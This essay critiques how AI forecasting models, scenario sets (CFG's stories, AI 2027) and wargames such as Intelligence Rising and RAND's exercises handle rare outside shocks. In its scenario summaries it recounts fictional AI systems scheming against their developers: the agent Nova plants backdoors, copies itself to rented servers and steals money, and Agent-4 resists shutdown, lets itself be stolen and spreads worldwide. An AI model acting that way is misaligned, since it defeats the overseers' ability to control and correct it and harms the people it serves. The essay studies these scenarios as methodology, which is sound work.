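X_k(t) = α_k t + σ_k w(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

where α_k is a steady trend, w(t) is a random path made of many tiny movements, and σ_k sets how large those movements are. The sum in brackets is the familiar one, with a minus sign because each jump is a loss. For events that have happened, analysts can estimate the rate by dividing their number by the years observed, and the size by averaging the losses. For imagined events, both figures come from the underwriters. Multiplying rate by average size gives the expected loss per year, and adding up the observed and imagined types gives what the paper calls the process-knowable risk estimate.

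Carpenter and colleagues then compare this with the estimate of someone who doesn't write scenarios and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. That person's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × rate × size. In an invented example, if the underwriters expect a $200 billion disaster once a century, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and someone who notices a quarter of the risk underestimates the loss by $1.5 billion a year. They also underestimate how widely losses could vary. The benefit of writing scenarios is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if other people start to imagine the same dangers without them.

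This result is weaker than it looks because the paper measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true risk, and assumes that their errors in judging losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate losses, someone who ignores them could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do worry that one exaggerated estimate could push the total past a level at which a regulator would block or delay AI. They find that this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

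### Why the two groups should be separate

The main protection against exaggeration is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who set the probabilities. Writers try to produce a disturbing and believable story, and if they also set its probability, they may be convinced by their own work. Added detail often makes a story more persuasive, even though it can only make the story less probable. Underwriters who had no part in the writing are freer to say that the event is terrible and almost certain not to happen. This works only if they lower their probabilities as the stories become more extreme. The paper also assumes, without testing it, that the two groups are independent, which they would not be in any useful sense if they read the same blogs and feared the same things.

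The separation seems worth copying in AI scenario models, even on a small scale. One colleague could write the shocks, and another who hasn't heard the arguments for them could set their rates.

The level of detail is also a problem, because the chance of a bomb on that corner in Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, while a regulator needs to know the chance of any attack of roughly that kind. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details an underwriter needs to judge frequency and severity. The Treasury's request doesn't help, because the Treasury asks insurers only what the attack would cost, not how likely it is. The precedent is therefore good evidence that underwriters can estimate the severity of an imaginary event, but it provides no evidence that they can estimate its frequency.

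Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method treats shocks as independent, but real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Scenario writers may favour dramatic events or dangers they already understand. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might read the published stories and choose a harm that isn't in them, so the agency may have to keep some secret. The method also deliberately ignores slow change. They report no trial of the whole process and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

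### Using the same loop for funding

*Dark Speculation* models only losses, so using it for a sudden trillion-dollar investment would mean extending its method to gains. It would also require different experts. Terrorism underwriters have no special knowledge of funding rounds, so the second group might be people who finance start-ups or data centres. They would read a story about, say, a government fund backing a trailing lab, and estimate how often something similar happens and how many chips the lab would have a year later.

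The more serious change is that the average effect of shocks is a poor guide to who wins a race between labs. An insurer with enough capital can treat a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion and a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 billion as equally expensive, since both cost $10 billion a year on average. But when shocks in the example above came in pairs, mean growth rose more than sevenfold, while the chance of overtaking rose only from 26% to 39%. A designer who borrows the loop should therefore feed the rate and size of shocks into a simulation separately instead of multiplying them.

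### Events outside current AI forecasting models

AI forecasters have mostly dealt with outside events in simpler ways, and some models leave them out. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much a rational planner would invest in chips and other capital, given the returns from automating work. Users can change many of its settings, but the model does not represent an investor who bets a trillion dollars on a hunch. This omission is reasonable in a model meant to explore how investment and automation affect each other, but it becomes a problem when readers treat the output as a complete forecast.

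The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, adjusts its models' results by hand. In its April 2025 forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, it published results from two models and a separate "all-things-considered" estimate that allowed for factors the models left out. For Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028, but his overall estimate was 2030. When the group released a new model that December, he again chose a later date than the model gave, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

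Publishing both figures is good practice because it shows readers how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from the forecaster. But a single adjustment combines shocks with other things, such as a mistake in an equation or a gradual shortage of data. Shocks with opposite effects can also cancel out. If a forecaster thinks a war over Taiwan would delay AI by three years and a giant investment would bring it forward by three, and considers them equally likely, the adjustment to the average date is zero. The forecast then reflects neither event, although either would change what a government should do.

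The remaining option is to widen the range of dates. Surveys give some idea of how uncertain the subject is. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. A modeller who offers a range of only two or three years should have a good reason to be so much more certain. Widening the range is honest, but readers still don't learn what might happen or which lab would benefit. A modeller who widens it equally in both directions also assumes that delays and accelerations are equally likely.

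There is little evidence on which approach works best. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can check whether hand adjustments have made predictions better or worse. They want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential compute-centric models, as happens with climate models.

A forecaster could make that easier by splitting the adjustment into two numbers. Let w be the chance that something outside the model dominates the outcome. The overall probability is then

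P = (1 − w) × P_model + w × P_outside

where P_model is the model's answer and P_outside is the forecaster's answer if an outside event takes over. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030, the forecaster puts w at 30%, and the chance in those cases is only 20%. The overall figure is 48%. Someone who disagrees can then say whether they think outside events are less likely than that or less damaging. If the model already simulates funding shocks, w should cover only the events that remain.

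## Writing shocks into scenario narratives

A written scenario has to describe specific outside events, whereas a forecaster can give such events a 30% chance of deciding the future without describing any. The scenario can show who reacts to a shock, in what order and with what result, even if nobody can estimate how often such shocks happen. The writer still has to decide where to put the shock, and each of the usual options has a drawback.

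| Form | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A branch point in one story | How two futures with the same past come apart | Readers see the shock in only one setting |
| A separate scenario built on the shock | A long chain of consequences, in detail | Readers can't see how the story would have gone otherwise |
| One shock in every scenario of a set | Whether a plan survives the shock under different conditions | Three shocks in five scenarios mean fifteen more versions to write |

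Writing the same shock into several scenarios can be worth the extra work, because it may reveal that the shock helps in one future and does harm in another. Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario-planning research group, points out that people might prefer advanced AI in five years to advanced AI in twenty if AI systems are easy to make safe, and the reverse if they are hard to make safe. A trillion-dollar investment that speeds up AI would then be good in the first case and terrible in the second.

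### Twenty-five drivers, nine switches

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote the scenario set *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 drivers that could change important decisions about AI and cut them to nine, each with two possible states. One driver is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement.

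Nine drivers with two possible states each give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity and took comments from 20 experts. It ended up with five stories, each with two endings.

Two-state drivers let analysts check every pair for contradictions, but they hide differences of size. One of the nine drivers is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Read literally, "yes" covers an American lead of ten months, a tie and a Chinese lead. CFG excluded futures that combined this "yes" with a single developer a year ahead of everyone else, unless there was an international agreement. That combination is contradictory if the developer in front is American, but not if it is Chinese, so CFG also excluded futures in which a Chinese developer was a year ahead, without arguing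 that they were implausible.

CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the peaceful version is unlikely. This is a fair way to save space, but a reader who forgets it could mistake CFG's starting assumption that powerful open models lead to attacks for a finding.

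Investment is not one of the nine drivers, so none of them would specifically represent a sudden trillion dollars for one lab. Investment does appear in the background of the stories, drying up in one and paying off spectacularly in another.

### Causes that CFG left out

CFG excluded some drivers as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effects on the nine core drivers. These included a global economic crisis, a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off AI chips, and the 2024 US presidential election.

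Keeping a shock's effects and dropping its cause is the same idea as an effect group. It works well for the economic crisis, which CFG expected to matter mostly by depriving developers of money and so delaying automated AI research. A technical obstacle could cause a similar delay. Leaving out the election was also reasonable, since the result came halfway through the project and became part of the baseline.

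Taiwan is much harder to treat this way. According to CFG, losing Taiwan's chips could set off a world economic crisis, slow the growth of computing power and intensify the arms race. CFG chose its nine drivers to be as independent as possible, and an event that moves several of them at once undoes that independence. CFG also thought that China might act against Taiwan as a last resort if it feared falling behind in AI. In that case, the crisis would be a result of the arms race as well as upstream of it.

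The economic crisis and Taiwan both reappear in the finished stories, published as CFG's *The future of AI*. In "Plateau", a trade war pushes America towards recession just as developers run out of good training data. Progress stalls, and readers can't tell whether a lack of money or a lack of data caused this. A government would want to know which it was, because investors can return within a couple of years but more good data may never appear.

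### Incidents inside the stories

"Plateau" has the cleanest branch in the set because its two endings share a past and at first differ only in whether a training run works. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful tools. In the other it works, a rival publishes a similar model, a research group strips out its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. Nobody in the story chooses whether the run works, so the branch helps readers prepare for both results but gives them no decision to argue about.

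"Arms race" has two endings. The United States refuses a Chinese offer to pause military AI, and a month later China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other. CFG had assumed that the race would end in open conflict, and wrote the second ending after reviewers suggested a long standoff. Comparing the endings is useful for anyone planning for a Taiwan crisis, but it can't show what the crisis itself changes, because both endings include one. The crisis also isn't among the assumptions listed at the start of the story.

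CFG built its whole "Diplomacy" scenario on a shock. An AI agent called Nova has planted backdoors in FrontierAI's systems. When a user presses it to make quick money, it copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly by phishing. Within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas, and governments soon agree to fund research jointly. The detail is valuable because a reader can follow how a small theft leads to a summit, a hotline between presidents and a limited US–China agreement. But both endings come after the breach, so the scenario doesn't show what would happen without it.

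A much worse incident has less effect on AI in "Take-off". Terrorists use an open model without safeguards to design a virus and release it at an international airport. Several travellers fall ill and a few die. Governments tighten biosecurity, yet within months AI systems are running entire organisations. This may be realistic, because the economy depends on AI by then. But "Diplomacy" has a different incident, date and surrounding world, so readers can't tell from the two stories why a theft redirects world politics but a biological attack doesn't.

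Putting the Nova breach into all five scenarios would help distinguish between these explanations. In "Arms race", American officials keep quiet when China steals FrontierAI's models, so they might well hide Nova's escape too, and no summit would follow. In "Plateau", agents may be too unreliable to escape. CFG said a RAND study provides a template for testing AI futures against outside shocks, but CFG didn't run the same shock through all of its own scenarios.

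### DeepSeek and the missing likelihoods

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones. CFG responded with an updated ending for "Take-off", in which more developers in more countries share the lead. CFG was right to react, but the new material didn't go through its structured sessions with experts, which had taken place in November 2024.

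The way CFG revised its scenarios is more doubtful. Its nine drivers already included a narrow American lead and powerful open-weight models, so DeepSeek's release was not a new kind of event for it. The release was evidence that both conditions were more likely than people had thought. Because CFG had decided not to give likelihoods, it could respond only by changing a story.

CFG left out likelihoods to keep policymakers' attention on each possibility and the decisions leading to it. This is defensible for a set of scenarios meant to prepare people, and ten invented percentages would have been worse. But CFG still made judgments about likelihood. It discarded combinations for being implausible, and one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive AI scenarios "are unlikely". Readers will also form their own estimates, and some will probably assume the ten endings are equally likely. CFG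 could easily have added a rough ranking with reasons, or a plain warning that some endings are more likely than others.

### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells nearly everything as one story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research with a series of AI agents. In autumn 2027 its researchers find signs that the latest, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives.

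This branch depends on a decision, so readers can ask what would have changed it. If two of the ten had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. The story never identifies the ten, but it hints at what could have changed the vote. The White House considered replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gave up after employees protested, and the chief executive suggested the compromise that let work continue at nearly full speed. With a different person in that job, the vote might have been different. Rewriting the meeting with a more cautious chief executive could have tested this.

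The two endings shouldn't be given equal weight, because the AI Futures Project wrote them differently. It wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It then wrote the hopeful ending by steering events toward a good outcome, which was harder because the starting point was so bad. Eli Lifland, a co-author, described the process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find believable geopolitics for it. Writing a narrative exposed this difficulty, which a list of probabilities would not have done.

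But the hopeful ending depends on luck as well as the vote. OpenBrain also switches to a safer way of building AI, and the method works, although the people in the story can't be sure that it will. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier there than it should. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and the method fails, would have separated the effect of the decision from the effect of luck. Without it, a reader could easily conclude that two votes are enough to secure a good outcome.

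### How likely the authors thought it was

Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They wrote what they thought most likely on large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, but often had to choose something improbable on small ones. He recalled estimating a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% that the AI would have the particular goals it ends up with in the story, but any other specific goals would have been unlikely too.

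He also warned against always choosing the likeliest next step, the habit that kept wild cards out of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. AI 2027 covers about 33 months, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 3% a month, it should contain one such event on average, and the chance of none is only 37%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more. He said the drawback is that critics can pick out any one of these events and call it absurd.

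The date caused a similar confusion. When the work began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, so he thought superhuman AI was as likely to arrive before that year as after it. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. When possible dates stretch far into the future, the mode usually comes earlier than the median. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

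### Three companies close together

The story also kept one company dominant after its authors had stopped believing in a single leader. According to AXRP, OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started in early 2024. The race looked closer by publication, but they left OpenBrain in front because one such change in a detailed story alters everything after it. Lifland now thinks they could have foreseen the close race, because OpenAI's lead came mostly from using large amounts of computing power before others did.

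The AI Futures Project later published a separate scenario on this point, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The rivals merge, their model helps to test Agent-4, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The President can give that order more easily when another American company has a model to fall back on.

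The outcome can't be credited to competition alone, however, because the scenario also deliberately makes Agent-4 resist being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and later spreads itself around the world. The introduction also lists smaller changes: safety is slightly easier to achieve, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI is more persuasive. A more competent government might have shut Agent-4 down even without a rival company to rely on. The scenario holds the dates constant to keep the comparison clear, which was also a reason to leave the government unchanged.

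### Why a good story seems more likely than it is

Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen. If ten events each have a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones occurred, all ten happen only about 35% of the time. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

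In one experiment they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. But its average estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

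People can still make the error when they compare the statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option.

The Poland result proves that the two groups' judgments were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. People who heard only about a suspension may not have thought of any way it could happen. If so, the story reminded the other group of a real danger and also made them exaggerate it.

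Philip Tetlock found a related problem when several stories compete. In experiments he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts worked through scenarios for the future of Canada, including some in which Quebec left. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Each story had made its own ending easier to believe, and the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the other endings enough. To use invented numbers, someone might start with 70% for no change, 20% for a looser union and 10% for a split, and finish with 75%, 40% and 30%, which makes 145%. The experts most open to different points of view were the most affected, which is a problem because scenario exercises try to encourage that openness.

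Vivid stories can also lead whole institutions to focus on one danger. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites research by Nancy Kanwisher showing that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for such an attack favours keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

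### Scenarios as preparation

Defenders of scenarios reply that these stories, like defence plans, are meant to prepare people, not to estimate probability. Convergence Analysis adds that forecasting has done poorly on AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters only narrowly beat chance. In a later one, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated AI's risks for months without agreeing. A government can test a plan against several futures while such disagreements remain.

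A story can also expose a missing step in a plan, even if the story is improbable. AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny", Lawfare reports. A detailed account is likely to reveal whether the plan works only if an official does something that no official would do. The group's *AI 2040* follows the American and Chinese governments as they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

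This reply is right about what scenarios are good for, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Preparation costs money and, as the nuclear example shows, can create dangers of its own. Convergence Analysis itself accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone must then decide which scenarios are likelier. It makes sense to use the stories first to find out what could happen, then set them aside and estimate the probabilities. Anyone who gives percentages to CFG's ten endings should include a generous share for "none of these" and make the total 100.

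### Rules for the writer

Writers should label a shock as an assumption and explain why they chose it. A story might open with, "We assume that in March 2028 a state investment fund gives a trailing lab a trillion dollars. We chose this to see how the leading lab would respond, not because we expect it." Readers can then debate the leading lab's response without first having to believe the investment is likely.

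The cause and effect of a shock need separate sentences. Here, the cause is whatever persuades the fund to invest, and the effect is how many chips the lab gets, when they arrive and who goes without them. Readers who find the investment implausible may still accept the effect, because a merger could have much the same result. Separating the two also guards against the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than one of its parts. If the investment has a 4% chance of happening and would then give the lab a 25% chance of taking the lead (both figures are invented), the whole story has only a 1% chance.

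Apart from the shock, everything in the scenario should stay as it was. Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions about technology and politics. This rule is too strict for the shock itself. In 2020 it meant avoiding stories that relied on machine-learning methods that didn't yet exist, which would have excluded much of what AI has since done. The rule works better for the rest of the story, so a scenario that includes one large departure shouldn't also assume a wiser government.

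Finally, the writer should tell the same story without the shock, over the same dates and with the same people. In "Diplomacy", the company EthosAI announces in February 2029 that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and asks the US and Chinese governments to ban anything more powerful. It might have done so even if Nova had never escaped. If the two governments still reach much the same agreement a year or two later in the version without the shock, the breach affected only the timing. If they ignore EthosAI, the agreement depended on a $140,000 theft, and a government that wants such an agreement should not count on getting one.

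## Putting shocks into wargames and tabletop exercises

In a game, the players decide how to react to a shock, instead of one writer deciding for everyone, and they may do something that no writer would have thought of. But the organisers still choose most of the shocks and often decide whether the players' responses work, so a result that seems to come from the players may depend heavily on the organisers' choices.

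### Who controls the shock

Organisers usually introduce a shock as an inject, an event they add during play. They can schedule it in advance, leave it to cards or dice, or make it up on the spot. Some games also let players propose shocks.

| Device | How a shock enters the game | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inject | The organisers announce a prepared event at a set time | The scenario writer, before play |
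| Event cards | Someone draws from a shuffled deck | Whoever wrote the deck, though chance picks the card |
| Dice table | Someone rolls and looks up the result | Whoever wrote the table |
| Matrix game | A player proposes an event and the others argue about it | The players, and whoever weighs their arguments |
| Free judgement | The facilitator decides that something happens | The facilitator, during play |

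The organisers also need a method of adjudication, which means deciding the outcome of players' actions. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes two extremes. Under rigid adjudication, the rules settle every outcome, as in most board games, which need no referee. Under free adjudication, expert referees work out what would follow from the players' actions and describe the new situation. Most AI games combine the two.

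In a matrix game, people settle outcomes by listing reasons why a player would or would not achieve a goal, as Hogan and Brennen (2024) explain in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. In a common version, the player then rolls two dice, adds one point for each strong argument in favour, subtracts one for each strong argument against, and succeeds with a total of seven or more. The chance of success is 58% when both sides have the same number of strong arguments, and one extra strong argument in favour raises it to 72%.

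Those odds suit ordinary actions, such as opening trade talks. They are far too high for a rare event, because a player who proposed that a state fund give their lab a trillion dollars would get the money more than half the time unless somebody argued well against it. Even a double six comes up once in 36 rolls, so for anything rarer the facilitator needs percentage dice and a probability estimate that doesn't depend on who argues best.

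### A deck of forty misfortunes

HAIWIRE is a card game from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that finds new technology for American intelligence agencies. The players run an organisation whose AI system has caused harm. Under the *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, they draw an incident card, whose colour indicates whether to expect two, three or four injects, and discuss each inject for about two minutes. They then roll a ten-sided die. Their response fails on a 1 to 7, partly succeeds on an 8 or 9, and succeeds completely on a 10, which ends the incident.

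The deck contains 40 injects. In one, a fire destroys the data used to build the system. In another, the last living founder publicly breaks with the company and demands that its leaders resign. Shuffling stops anyone from saving the founder card for a dramatic moment, but it doesn't make the frequencies realistic. The founder's attack is as likely as a software supplier's routine audit, because the deck has one card for each. If audits are ten times as common in real life, the deck needs ten audit cards for each founder card.

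The players' decisions also don't affect the odds. A brilliant plan and a hopeless one each have a 10% chance of complete success. The rules let players use an ordinary six-sided die instead, with a 6 as complete success, which raises the chance to 17%. Over four injects, leaving aside a few cards that bring good news, this change of die, which has nothing to do with AI, raises the chance of at least one complete success from 34% to 52%.

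None of this does much harm in a game meant to start a conversation, which HAIWIRE seems to do well, but it would matter if somebody counted how often companies survived. Shuffling the deck also leaves a person with some control, since HAIWIRE's dealer may replace any card to spare players an upsetting subject. The rule is kind, but anyone comparing games should record which cards the dealer removed.

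### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising began with hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. The players negotiated and took private and public actions, and then the facilitator told them how the world had changed. The facilitator decided which actions succeeded, sometimes using random numbers, so the results depended heavily on their own view of how the world works.

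To get surprises from the players, the designers asked for actions that were realistic but not too cautious. They suggested that about one in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of being done in reality. If eight players followed this suggestion and each took one action per turn, 57% of turns would contain at least one such action. Each surprise has a reason behind it, because it comes from a player trying to achieve something in their role. But the method covers only what somebody in the game could choose to do, so it leaves out investors' decisions, since nobody plays the investors.

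A more structured version followed, with eight roles: the president and defence chief of the United States, their counterparts in China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation had a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide between research and products. Research followed a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on earlier ones, and players rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. A score called "world chaos" tracked global instability.

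The later game, reviewed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, keeps the four teams and combines several of the devices. Dice decide US elections, but the facilitator adjusts the odds to reflect what has happened in the game. The facilitator can also introduce technical breakthroughs. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a last dice roll determines whether it is safe.

Adjusting the election odds is sensible, since a president who has just lost a trade war should find it harder to win. But if the facilitator lowers the president's chance from 50% to 30% and players see only the roll, the result looks like pure chance even though it partly depends on the facilitator's judgement. Announcing the odds and the reason before the roll would take a few seconds and let players object.

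The safety roll creates a different problem, because chance can hide how well a group played. If the odds of a safe result are 50% (an invented figure), two groups that made identical choices all day have a 50% chance of opposite endings, one with a thriving world and one with a catastrophe. People will probably remember the ending, but the odds just before the roll are a much better measure of how well they played. Facilitators should record those odds for every game and compare them instead of the endings.

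### What 43 games showed

Across the games, teams often reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was critical, since a lead in AI gives little advantage if a rival can steal it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Unexpected crises could change the whole direction of a game.

The games are better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of whether there will be one. The teams did race, but the designers had built a game about a race and given it to teams with opposing interests. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says the project "validates" growing alarm about runaway competition. The finding about crises needs similar care, because the facilitator introduced some of the crises and decided how much damage they did.

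Players also resisted the idea that one company could take control of the future. They may have been right, since a government would have strong reason to step in if it saw a company about to become more powerful than itself. Or they may have found the idea too strange to take seriously, as Ridgway's colleagues did with an attack on Pearl Harbor. The rules encourage resistance too, because three of the four teams lose if one company wins.

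In a simulation, a trillion-dollar funding shock speeds up a trailing lab without opposition, but in a game the other teams can tax the lab, nationalise it, sabotage its data centres or offer it a merger. A facilitator who wants to show players a world run by one company has to override these responses, and from then on the facilitator, rather than the players, decides what happens.

The team admits that they pushed stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally. Their main safeguard is the debrief. In the early version, the facilitator revealed everything hidden once play ended, and players recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues call this crucial for challenging a facilitator's biases. Players should be able to spot a single implausible ruling this way, but they are less likely to notice a habit, such as always letting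 cyberattacks succeed, because most of them see only one game.

### The same crisis every time

RAND's AI crisis games, called Day After AGI exercises, use scheduled injects, which are events introduced at planned points in the game. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 people play senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The organisers write the crisis beforehand, and it usually gets worse in the second of the two turns.

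One of these games, the Two Moonshots scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is built on a funding shock. American intelligence learns that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That sum is about 1.7 times the most any AI lab has received at once. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

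Participants asked whether 12 months was credible and argued about whether money, energy or data was holding AI companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or classified data. Their willingness to risk a confrontation with China depended on how large and lasting they thought the first-mover advantage would be. A simulation would have needed numbers for all of this before it could run, while the game showed which numbers officials would ask for.

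The exercise can't show what difference China's $200 billion announcement made, because all six runs included it. Perhaps the participants would have recommended the same investment if China had announced $20 billion, or nothing. By the second turn they were also reacting to the American company's claim, so their responses mix the effects of two shocks.

In a second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, the organisers at first hide the cause of the shock. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading around the world. In their *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants who blamed China wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan, while those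 who blamed a rogue AI wanted to cooperate rapidly with China, and the two responses were incompatible. A designer who grouped shocks only by their effects would have put both causes in one entry and missed this difference.

Using the same script makes runs easier to compare, but not fully comparable. The organisers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs, and the groups were very different. Nine of the twelve people in the third group were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former government official. If those two groups disagreed, their different levels of experience would explain it as well as anything in the scenario.

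RAND runs enough games to leave the main shock out of some of them, which would show how much of what officials recommend is a response to that shock. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations.

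The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027. Its games are longer and more open than RAND's, and somebody plays the AI systems. A player's account, *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, mentions one game in which the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected in reality, and led an international agreement to pause. Giving a leader unusual traits puts one person's influence into a game from the start, instead of announcing a surprise halfway through. But the player thought China could have been bolder in a game, and wanted to try again with a more aggressive approach. The same American leadership might not have reached an agreement if a different person had played China.

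### Why rolling for rare events teaches little

It seems fair to let dice decide whether a rare shock happens. Suppose that the designers of Intelligence Rising had rolled a twenty-sided die at the start of each game, with a 1 meaning that a trailing lab receives a trillion dollars. The chance of the shock would be 5% per game. Over 43 games, the chance that it never happened would be

0.95⁴³ ≈ 11%

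It would have a further 25% chance of happening exactly once. On average it would happen about twice, so four years of work would produce about two games featuring the event the designers wanted to study. If both ended in war, nobody could tell whether the money was responsible or the players were unusually aggressive. Dice work much better for common events, such as an election with even odds, which would go each way about 20 times in 43 games.

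The alternative is to impose the shock in half the games and correct for its rarity afterwards. Suppose a team runs 40 games, 20 with the investment and 20 without. The two governments sign an agreement in 10 of the games with the investment and 4 of those without (all invented figures). If the investment has a 5% chance of happening in reality, the overall chance of an agreement is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 20% = 21.5%

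Counting all 40 games equally would give 35%, which is far too high because it treats a rare shock as if it had a 50% chance of happening. Doubling the estimated chance of the shock from 5% to 10% raises the weighted figure only to 23%. A more useful finding is that the shock seems to raise the chance of an agreement by 30 percentage points, a comparison that doesn't depend on how likely the shock is.

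Even with forty games, that difference is very uncertain, with a usual 95% range of about 2 to 58 points. If the designer had rolled dice to decide whether the shock happened, probably only two games would have included it, and almost any difference could have been luck. However, the split leaves fewer ordinary games, so the overall figure of 21.5% is somewhat less precise than it would have been with dice. The split is still the better choice for a designer who wants to understand the shock, though not for someone who only wants the overall figure.

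The designer should toss a coin for each group to decide whether it gets the shock, before the facilitator meets the group. Otherwise the facilitator may give the shock to the groups that seem able to handle it. Players shouldn't know that the chance is one in two, or they will prepare for something that real governments have little reason to expect. If players can make the event more likely, for example by courting investors, one fixed probability won't fit every game.

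### The facilitator as a player

Even when a shock is assigned by coin toss, somebody must decide its consequences. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common methods of deciding outcomes fail when a game explores a new problem on which there is little experience or data. He gives information warfare and regional nuclear war as examples, and a race to build superhuman AI surely belongs with them. He blames two mistakes by organisers, who assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are really dominant players, and who treat the players' decisions as the game's main output.

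His word "dominant" fits, because if a facilitator rules that a cyberattack has destroyed the leading lab's data centre, everything for the rest of the day follows from that ruling. Few players make a decision that important. A report that lists only the players' decisions therefore leaves out the ones that mattered most, and readers may take "the United States chose to retaliate" as a finding about the United States when the facilitator had left it little choice.

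Other people can also influence the adjudicators. Downes-Martin's *The Three Witches of War Gaming* warns game directors about their own bosses, sponsors, and senior players. An AI lab may dislike seeing its fictional counterpart cause a disaster in an exercise it sponsors, and a facilitator who hopes to be invited back may avoid that outcome.

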